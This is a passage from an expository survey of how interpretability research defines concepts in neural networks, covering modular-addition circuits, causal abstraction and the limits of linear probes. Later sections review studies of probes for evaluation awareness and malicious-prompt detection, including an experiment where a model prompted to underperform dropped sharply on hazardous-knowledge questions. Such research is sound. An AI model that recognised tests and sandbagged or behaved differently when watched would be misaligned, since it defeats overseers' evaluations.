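The examples a language model writes from a description may all fit it but cover only part of it. If the trait is "telling people what they want to hear", the model might write many flattering answers and few that accept a false claim, so the vector would mostly track flattery. Uneven coverage can also inflate generative scores for feature labels. Suppose a feature responds only to cows but has the label "farm animals". If eight of the ten sentences written from the label mention cows, the label scores 80%.

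The instructions can also add a confounder, because every answer that displays the trait comes from a model instructed to display it. The vector may therefore partly represent playing a role. If so, it could work well on new answers to the same kind of instruction but less well on a model that acquired the trait through training.

Researchers can have another language model discard answers that do not show the trait, but if it works from the same description, it may misread it in the same way as the model that wrote the answers. Checking some of the examples by hand, as Huang and colleagues did, is slower but avoids this problem. Researchers have to check the examples before computing the vector, because the description affects the vector only through them.

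## Defining a concept by the computation that sorts the inputs

A network that sorts inputs already has a procedure for doing so, and researchers can treat that procedure as the intension of the concept. Unlike labelled examples and written descriptions, this definition comes from inside the network. Two networks would share a concept only if they used the same procedure, so sorting inputs into the same groups would not be enough. The definition has the advantage of covering every input, including those nobody has tried, because the network's weights determine what it does with each one. However, the procedure is difficult to identify because researchers have to find it among a great many arithmetic operations and decide which of them matter.

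### Tables and rules

We can think of a function as a table of inputs and outputs or as a rule for calculating the outputs. For example, one rule adds 5 to a number and then doubles the result, while another doubles the number and then adds 10. Both turn 3 into 16, and they give the same output as each other for every other number because 2(n + 5) = 2n + 10. Mathematicians usually count them as one function because their tables are identical, although the rules are different.

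These rules give the same output for every input, but we can tell them apart by interfering with the calculation. If a machine skips the last step, the input 3 gives 8 under the first rule and 6 under the second. Researchers can interfere with a neural network similarly, because they can change any number in it while it runs.

Researchers who define concepts by computation favour modular addition as a test case. It is the arithmetic of clocks, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. The addition table is finite, with 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries for p = 59, so researchers can check a network's answer for every entry. If two networks get every entry right, they can differ only in how they compute the answers.

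### The Clock and the Pizza

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, they got nearly all the others right too. Nanda and colleagues found that the networks first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built a general method, after which a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The early and late networks therefore gave the same answers on the training pairs but used different procedures to compute them.

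The general method places the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour dial, the number t sits at an angle of 30t degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network stores each number as a pair of coordinates, (cos x, sin x), so it adds angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

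For 10 and 3, this gives the point (0.87, 0.5), which is at 30°. The network then scores each possible answer c by how close c's point is to this one. The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, and it is highest when c is the correct answer.

On a single circle of 113 numbers, the correct answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours. The network therefore uses five circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and adds the scores. Only the correct answer scores highest on all five.

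In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza, that starts from the same circle. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

| Pair | Answer | Sum of angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
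|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 390° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 11 and 2 | 1 | 390° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 390° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 240° | None | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | None | 0 |

Doubling the midpoint's direction, t, gives the answer's position. Twice 15° is 30°, and twice 195° is 390°, which is the same position as 30°. The network can do this approximately without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, can easily compute absolute values.

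The last two rows show the Pizza's weakness. Opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The score for an answer is roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides. Their Pizza network compensated by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

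Both trained networks answered every question correctly, but in one of them the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. That network's score for the correct answer depended heavily on the distance between a and b, unlike the other network's. The algorithm a network learned depended largely on how much it could use attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, because attention makes multiplication possible.

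The two networks have the same table only if the output is the final answer. If the output is the full list of scores, their tables differ too. Even the extensional comparison therefore requires deciding what counts as output.

### Disagreement about whether the algorithms differ

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm. In the first layer after attention, each unit receives about cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), one wave for each number. If the shifts φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the units together carry only the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the units keep the two points separate.

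In hundreds of trained networks, the shifts nearly always matched, whether the network was supposed to use the Pizza or the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined two networks released by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind. In both, a group of first-layer units formed a disc like the Pizza's, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the group's variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

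Zhong and colleagues relied on the final scores and how they respond to small changes in the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at an intermediate layer. Two networks can share a representation at one layer and still differ in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between a and b.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe the Clock and Pizza circuits as versions of a more abstract algorithm, though they accept that the circuits may differ in detail. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close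 together on it, and the groups overlap most at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

Other work suggests that the networks share something at this level. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that many studies of modular addition have found the circular arrangement. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that receives and produces images.

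### Removing, copying and swapping activations

The simplest causal test is ablation, in which researchers remove part of a network's activity and see what it can no longer do. When Nanda and colleagues removed the components for the five circles, accuracy fell to chance. Removing everything else slightly improved performance. This is good evidence that the network relies on those circles, although ablation alone does not show how it uses them.

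In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the network into another, as Huang and colleagues did to test neuron labels. A successful patch shows that the activation carries enough information to change the answer, but many algorithms might use that information.

Causal abstraction tests a complete proposal about the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The input is two pairs of items, and the question is whether the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different". The proposed high-level model has two intermediate variables:

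- B₁ is 1 if the items in the first pair are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- B₂ is 1 if the items in the second pair are the same, and 0 otherwise.

The answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

The input "square, square; star, circle" gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, and the input "moon, star; circle, circle" gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. The answer to both is "no". But if we copy B₂ from the second input into the first, both variables are 1 and the model's answer becomes "yes". Researchers make the same swap in the network by copying the activations they think correspond to B₂. If the network's answer also changes to "yes", that supports the proposal, especially since neither original run produced a "yes". The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

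The general condition is τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the network and H is the high-level model. The map ω matches each intervention i on the network with an intervention on H, and τ translates the network's state into values of H's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same result as making the matching intervention on H.

In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, B₁ corresponds to two units, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). The two outputs are equal only when x₁ = x₂. In an earlier study of the same task, however, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the variables to groups of units in a trained network until they rotated the activation space. Each variable then corresponded to a set of directions.

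### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes causal evidence part of the definition of representing a concept. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- **Coactivation:** the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

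Freiesleben gives the example of a part that is active whenever a network adds and that the network needs to solve ordinary addition problems. The first condition, coactivation, concerns the concept's extension (the inputs it applies to) and is roughly what probes and overlap scores measure. The second, functional role, concerns the procedure. A unit that was active for every photo of an airplane but didn't affect the model's answer would meet only the coactivation condition.

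If we take the definition literally, a part that is active on every input and essential to everything the model does would represent every concept the model has learned. Coactivation should therefore also require the part to be less active on inputs that are not instances of the concept.

Freiesleben uses the conditions to question the results of Network Dissection, which labelled as many as 37 units in one network as airplane detectors. A follow-up study found that removing units lowered accuracy on the affected class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 would probably do little harm. This does not follow, because the units may be redundant. If so, the other 36 could compensate for the loss of one, but removing all 37 could do much more damage. The follow-up result is better evidence against the narrower claim that a single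 unit represents "airplane".

Geiger and colleagues also require that a representation be capable of being wrong, a condition that comes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, one of the paper's authors. This brings back Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a network fits the same-or-different model except that it treats one particular pair of different items as the same. A rival model whose variable means "the same, or this particular pair" will fit the network better, and under that model the network makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might still prefer the original model because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it.

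### Several explanations of one network

A causal test can also accept incompatible explanations of the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

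They first looked for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then listed the logic gates that the units in each circuit might be computing. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

One reason for the large number is that a unit produces a range of values, so someone has to choose a cut-off between "false" and "true". Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when inputs A and B are both false, 1 when only one is true, and 2 when both are true. The unit computes "A or B" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "A and B" with a cut-off of 1.5.

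Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for activations that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. So swapping activations did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation when the search started with circuits.

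These counts probably overstate the problem for richer tasks. XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so there are few inputs on which an interpretation could fail. A circuit with a harmless extra connection also counts as a separate circuit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not confined to XOR.

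We may not need a unique explanation at all. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions from different starting points, and they use whichever is convenient. If the aim is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. Having several is more of a problem when the claim is that the network has a particular concept. If a unit can be interpreted as representing "A or B" or as representing "A and B", and both interpretations pass the test, then passing does not establish either one.

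### How much of the procedure has to match

If every difference in computation counts, hardly any two models share a concept. For example, the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied would have a different concept of addition from a copy that used five other circles. But if no internal difference counts, a memorised table and the Clock algorithm have the same concept, and we are again defining the concept by its extension.

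In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's. They agree with Dmitry Vaintrob that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They think the right scale depends on what the explanation is for, so someone guaranteeing a model's safety may need more detail than someone trying to nudge its behaviour.

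Causal abstraction requires researchers to make the scale explicit by listing the variables of the high-level model. If the model has only inputs and an output, the test only checks the network's answers. Each intermediate variable adds predictions about swaps, which rules out some procedures. Networks that pass may still differ in anything the variables leave out, such as the choice of circles.

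Researchers also have to decide which translations from activations to variables to allow, and this decision can determine the result. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same-or-different task. It computes B₁ as before but calculates the final answer directly from all four items, so it has no separate variable for B₂. However, B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and the final answer agree, so a suitable translation can recover B₂ from them. With that translation, the circuit counts as implementing the original algorithm, even though many people would say it does something else. The translation is not linear, so a rule that allowed only linear translations would exclude it.

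The test rules out almost nothing if translations are unrestricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Even untrained networks with random weights reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy when the translations were non-linear. Requiring translations to be linear avoids this problem but may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, as some small networks do.

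Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm but deny that every implementation explains what a system can do, because a good explanation should also predict new cases. For example, a child who compares shapes and faces by the proposed algorithm should also be able to compare arrows after learning to tell up from down. A contrived translation that fits only the tested inputs gives no reason to expect this.

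*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that strict causal abstraction treats a match as all or nothing, while explanations can be partly right. Approximate versions exist, but someone must choose how much error to accept.

Even with all these choices made, a test based on swaps cannot distinguish every pair of procedures. It can separate two hypotheses with the same input-output table only if they predict different results for some swap. Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed one such test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. Geiger and colleagues identify its "resampling ablations" as the same kind of swap.

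Copying an intermediate result from one run into another can show whether a machine tests for divisibility by 6 with the digit test or with long division. One step of the digit test is to check whether the digits add up to a multiple of 3. If a machine uses this test, copying the result of that step from a run on 414 into a run on 422 should make it accept 422, which is even but not divisible by 6. A machine that uses long division has no such result to copy.

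Suppose two machines both use the digit test, but one adds the digits from left to right and the other from right to left. If the only intermediate variable in the hypothesis is whether the total is a multiple of 3, the hypothesis fits both machines equally well, and no swap of that variable will distinguish them. Including the running total as a variable would distinguish them, but it would not specify how each machine adds two digits.

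## How a change of inputs separates definitions that used to agree

Some rival procedures, such as the two ways of adding up digits, agree on every input. More often, two definitions of a concept agree on the inputs researchers have collected but disagree on others. Tools built on either definition then pass the same tests, and the difference shows only when the inputs change.

### The region of disagreement

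Let f and g be two rules that sort inputs into "yes" and "no", and let R be the set of inputs on which they give different answers. If test inputs come from a source P, an input falls in R with probability P(R), so the accuracies of the two rules can differ by at most P(R). When P(R) is close to zero, test scores on inputs from P will not distinguish the rules. But the tool may later receive inputs from another source, Q, and Q(R) can be large even when P(R) is small.

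The altered digit test for divisibility by 6, which allows only digit sums of 3, 6 and 9, is always correct below 48. Both rules stay the same for larger numbers, but from 48 to 100 the altered test is wrong for 48, 66, 78, 84 and 96, which is 5 of 53 numbers, or about 9%.

Suppose someone draws 1,000 random inputs from P and finds that f and g agree on all of them. If f and g disagree on a fraction p of inputs from P, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. So with 95% confidence, f and g disagree on at most about 0.3% of inputs from P. In 10 million messages from the same source, that allows up to about 30,000 disagreements.

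For messages from a different source, the calculation gives no bound. To get one, we would need to know how the sources differ. If no input is more than ten times as likely under Q as under P, then Q(R) is at most ten times P(R), or 3% here. But if Q contains a kind of input that never occurs in P, no such factor exists, and every input of that kind may lie in R.

### Definitions and distinctions

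Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, offers a way to describe this problem in *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* A person who teaches a concept by examples hopes that the learner will find the natural category T behind them. Armstrong contrasts this with a "distinction", which only has to return 1 for members of T and 0 for everything else within E, the environment the learner expects to meet. It can return anything for objects outside E.

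Someone who has seen only small black dogs, and nothing else that is small and black, can use the rule "small and black" to separate dogs from everything else they have seen. If they then travel and generalize from the dogs they remember, they will probably count white poodles as dogs. If they apply the rule instead, they will exclude the poodles and include small black rocks. Armstrong thinks neural networks typically fail by extending the rule when their inputs change.

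Having a Y chromosome is a real example of a good distinction, since it separates men from women fairly reliably. But people had a concept of maleness long before they knew about chromosomes, and male birds have no Y chromosome. Armstrong regards "featherless biped" as a distinction too. The Academy amended this definition as soon as Diogenes produced the plucked chicken, without debating whether the chicken might be human, so its members must already have had a concept of a human to judge the definition against.

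The contrast holds only if the examples lead to a natural category. Armstrong admits that there may be several candidates, and the "grue" example showed how hard it is to say what makes one of them natural. Unless we can say what does, "small and black" is just another hypothesis that fits the dogs seen so far. The idea of a distinction is still useful for describing what a set of labels can guarantee, which is correct sorting within E.

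Extending a concept in stages can also produce a different concept from extending it all at once. In Armstrong's example, a person who knows only small black dogs next meets wolves and Saint Bernards, and counts both as dogs. If they use this wider set as their new examples, they may end up with a category of dogs and wolves as they meet other animals. Someone who went straight from small black dogs to the full range of animals might exclude wolves. One commenter found the general claim plausible but this example unconvincing.

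Suppose a learner starts with 0 labeled "yes" and 10 labeled "no", then gives each new number the label of the nearest number already labeled.

| How the learner meets 4 and 6 | Label for 4 | Label for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Compares each with 0 and 10 only | Yes | No |
| Labels 4 first, then 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Labels 6 first, then 4 | No | No |

In the second row, 6 is closer to 4 than to 10, so it gets the label just given to 4. The same thing could happen with a probe if researchers used it to label new prompts and then retrained it on those labels.

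### A table of prompts

In formal concept analysis, the objects that fall under a concept are its extent and the properties they share are its intent. Each determines the other, but only within a fixed table, so the analysis can show exactly which new input separates two properties. Consider a table of four prompts:

| Prompt | Benchmark format | Being tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biology question from an exam dataset, with four options | Yes | Yes |
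| 2. Word problem from a mathematics benchmark | Yes | Yes |
| 3. User's request for a poem | No | No |
| 4. User's question about a holiday | No | No |

Prompts 1 and 2 are the only ones in benchmark format, and they are also the only ones with the property "being tested." The table therefore has one concept where we might have expected two, and each property implies the other.

Prompt 5, a new addition to the table, is a user's chat request rewritten as a multiple-choice question. It is in benchmark format, but nobody is testing the model with it. The prompts in benchmark format are now 1, 2 and 5, and they share nothing else, so benchmark format is now a separate concept. "Being tested" is not yet separate, because every test in the table is still in benchmark format. Separating it requires a sixth prompt, a test that reads like ordinary conversation.

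When two properties imply each other, refuting both implications therefore takes two counterexamples, one for each direction. Even with both, the analysis can separate only properties that have a column. If prompts 1, 2 and 6 come from published datasets and the others began as user messages, a column for "published dataset" would match "being tested" in every row.

### Evaluation prompts with and without the benchmark format

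Devbunova carried out this kind of separation with real prompts. The experiment used four groups:

- **Benchmark questions:** items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.
- **Users' requests:** opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.
- **Requests in benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
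- **Conversational evaluation:** opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations.

The users' requests originally had a median length of 113 characters, against 248 for the benchmark questions. To match the lengths, Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of requests from each range, which left 1,076 prompts in each of these two groups. The probes used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token.

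The standard probe trained only on benchmark questions and users' requests, as in earlier studies. The paired probe trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. At layer 24, the probes classified these shares of each group as evaluation:

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Conversational evaluation | Users' requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
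| Paired | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

If we weight the four groups equally, the standard probe's answers match the prompt's format 98% of the time and its purpose only 51%. Format and purpose always went together in the two groups the probe was trained on, so its near-perfect accuracy there didn't show which one it had learned.

Two further checks suggest that the probe responds specifically to layout. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote users' requests in formal academic language but kept their structure, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. The first multiple-choice rewrites sometimes included answers by accident, and the probe classified 55% to 70% of them as evaluation. Removing the answers made the rewrites look more like real benchmark questions, and the share rose to about 94%. The results were nearly the same at every layer reported.

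Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the standard probe, because the paired probe's test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts. Any rule that separates those groups would have scored well, including one based on where the text came from. For example, among prompts in benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten all the users' requests and none of the benchmark questions, so the probe could have recognized the requests by that model's writing style. Among the prompts in other formats, it could have distinguished scripted dialogue from messages to an assistant.

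A network's activations carry plenty of information about a prompt's origin. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a linear classifier on activations from the same Llama model to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. This shows that a rule based on origin would be easy to learn. It doesn't show what Devbunova's probe used, because Fomin's datasets were for detecting malicious prompts.

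The MuTual prompts are also doubtful examples of evaluation. Devbunova describes them as an approximation. Each is the first line of a dialogue, without the rest of the test item, so it is unclear in what sense it tests the model. The experiment would be more informative if DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote the benchmark questions, so that its style appeared under both labels, and if the conversational tests came from a dataset that the probe had never seen.

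Devbunova tried both probes on two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Neither probe classified any of the 920 prompts as evaluation. If "being tested" means that the prompt's purpose is to measure the model, the paired probe missed every case. If it means that a reader could recognise the prompt as a test, the result is less clearly wrong, because many of these prompts read like requests a malicious user might type. The training labels fit both definitions, so they could not settle which one the probe should follow.

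### Other probes for being tested

Nguyen and colleagues got a very different result on other safety tests. They built their main probe from 203 questions, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, by contrasting the activations for the answers "yes" and "no". They then applied it to four datasets for studying deception. The probe classified all the prompts in an insider-trading dataset as test-like, along with 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of a set of role-playing scenarios, and 37% of a set of short situations in which an AI has a reason to lie.

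These results don't contradict Devbunova's, since the two studies used different models, prompts and thresholds, but they do mean that whether safety tests "look like tests" to a model depends on which study's probe is used. Format may explain part of the pattern. The prompts about underperformance include questions with lettered options, and Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the probe wrongly classified real users' mathematics questions as tests when the questions resembled benchmark problems. Format explains the results for the insider-trading prompts poorly, because those prompts are long transcripts of an automated trader at work.

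Nguyen and colleagues also told the model that it was being evaluated and should therefore do badly, which cut its accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while telling the model in an added sentence that it was in real use recovered 83%. The researchers suspect that the model does not rely on this direction when it underperforms.

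Their probe had done much better than prompt length alone on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which seemed to rule out a superficial explanation. But Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier only on which words these prompts contained, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated real use. Results on this dataset therefore cannot show whether a probe detects evaluation or wording. The comparison does not show that counting words is the better method, because the classifier learned from the dataset's own labels and the probe did not.

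Noël also examined how the choice of training prompts affects the direction, pairing six framings of a task as an evaluation with six framings of it as real use and keeping the task text identical. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of framings averaged 0.37.

The choice of framings matters for claims that larger models are more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and probe score was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs of evaluation and real-use framings, and negative for the other 15. Changing only the real-use framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Correlations across four models are often unstable, but the trend for a given pair was largely the same on separate halves of the test prompts, and two other model families also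 had correlations of both signs.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) had applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 11 models. Noël rebuilt the directions for the four Qwen2.5 models among them after randomly swapping the "evaluation" and "real use" labels within pairs. These meaningless directions scored 70% to 116% as high as the published ones because the score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers. It counts a reversed ranking as a success, and with dozens of layers to choose from, almost any direction will separate the prompts in at least one. Noël's conclusion is only about what this measurement can show, not about whether models represent being tested.

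Heidari and colleagues used a cleaner definition, since their contrast pairs exclude most confounders. The resulting directions reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models they studied. However, they scored the directions on prompts from an honesty benchmark and a collection of real conversations, which also differ in topic, style and length.

Matched training pairs do not remove this problem. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for evaluation and another for formality. If "AI evaluator" is slightly more formal than "real user", the pairs might give the direction (1, 0.2). Two test sets with the same evaluation coordinate but a difference of 10 in formality would then differ by 2 in their scores.

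The steering results are harder to attribute to the test sets. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate each output from 0 to 3 for how much awareness of being evaluated it showed. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0, and a prompt's probe score was a poor predictor of whether the output would mention evaluation. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by up to 1.5 points in one model and 0.2 in another. So the direction is related to evaluation, but it might promote talk about evaluation regardless of whether the model represents its situation as one.

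A model's own judgments are another source of evidence. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to open models and asked them to identify the evaluations. The models made the same mistake as the standard probe, and the best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts because it called nearly everything in benchmark format an evaluation.

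Yet when Nayan and colleagues trained probes on some prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset and tested them on reworded versions of others, the AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. The most damaging rewrites reduced Gemma's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. The researchers infer that the model has an internal representation of evaluation that persists when the format changes. The probes may instead be tracking differences in subject matter between the two halves of the dataset, which rewording would largely preserve. Testing the same probes on Devbunova's four groups would help decide between these explanations.

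### Probes for malicious requests

Probes for malicious prompts can go badly wrong when the examples that define "malicious" come from too few sources. Maliciousness is a clearer concept than "being tested", and there are many independent datasets to check the probes against. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets.

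The probes mostly failed on other datasets. Across seven models and two harmful training sets, they detected at most 31% of the prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. In the worst cases, they did worse than a rule that ignores the prompt. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in the Dolly dataset, but only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier based on short sequences of words was almost as accurate as the probes on the original datasets, usually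 scoring above 95%.

After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the pattern of the harmful ones, the probes correctly classified at least 82% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the probes track instruction patterns. It is weaker evidence than the bread example, because the AdvBench results show that these probes classify most unfamiliar prompts as harmless anyway.

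Despite this failure, three of the models could recognise harm when asked directly. Wang and colleagues had them classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and they were right at least 96% of the time on both HarmBench and AdvBench. The models applied the description "harmful request" to new cases much better than probes trained on labelled examples did.

With more varied examples, the definitions disagree on fewer inputs. Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, attacks hidden in emails, and ordinary requests. In the usual test, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. For three other models, it fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

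Eleven of the datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to label a prompt correctly. But the gap was also large for datasets that contained both kinds. Fomin tried to remove the shortcut by deleting the 16 directions that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another. Apparently some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify an attack, so deleting it removes part of the concept too.

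Adding a description to the prompt helps a little, though perhaps not because of what it describes. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended an instruction to each message telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. On held-out datasets, this raised the AUROC by 0.038 for a Llama model and 0.032 for a Gemma model. When they replaced the labels with "A" and "B", which don't refer to harm, the gains were 0.036 and 0.027.

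Naming the real categories improved detection at a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms. But when the task was to rank prompts, asking for any classification mattered more than which criterion was stated, and the probe still had to learn what the categories meant from labelled training examples. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

Holding out whole datasets is a better test than holding out prompts, but it reduces the effective sample size. Fomin merged two closely related datasets before this test, which left 17. If a probe had passed on all 17, and new sources were like random draws from the same population, the calculation used for the 1,000 inputs would give an upper bound of 16% on the probe's failure rate on new sources, at 95% confidence. Collecting more prompts from the same 17 datasets would not lower that bound.

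## Truth: one concept, several sets of examples

Many simple statements on unrelated subjects have uncontroversial labels, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false), which should make truth easy to define by examples. Several groups have trained probes on such statements and concluded that language models represent truth along a direction in their activations. Other groups found that the probes failed on slightly different kinds of statements, so "truth" may not refer to the same concept in all these reports.

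### Facts and their negations

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. Using Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's method, they trained small neural networks as probes on statements about animals, companies, chemical elements and other subjects, then tested them on a subject left out of training. At the model's last layer, the probes were 83% accurate on scientific facts but 41% accurate, worse than guessing, on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

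This figure falls between the accuracies that two simple explanations predict, so neither quite fits. A probe that had learned "true and contains no negation" would reject every negated statement and be right about half the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong wherever it had previously been right, so its accuracy would fall to about 17%.

More examples helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added both the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations of statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts was then 53% at the last layer and 60% at the best of the three layers they tried.

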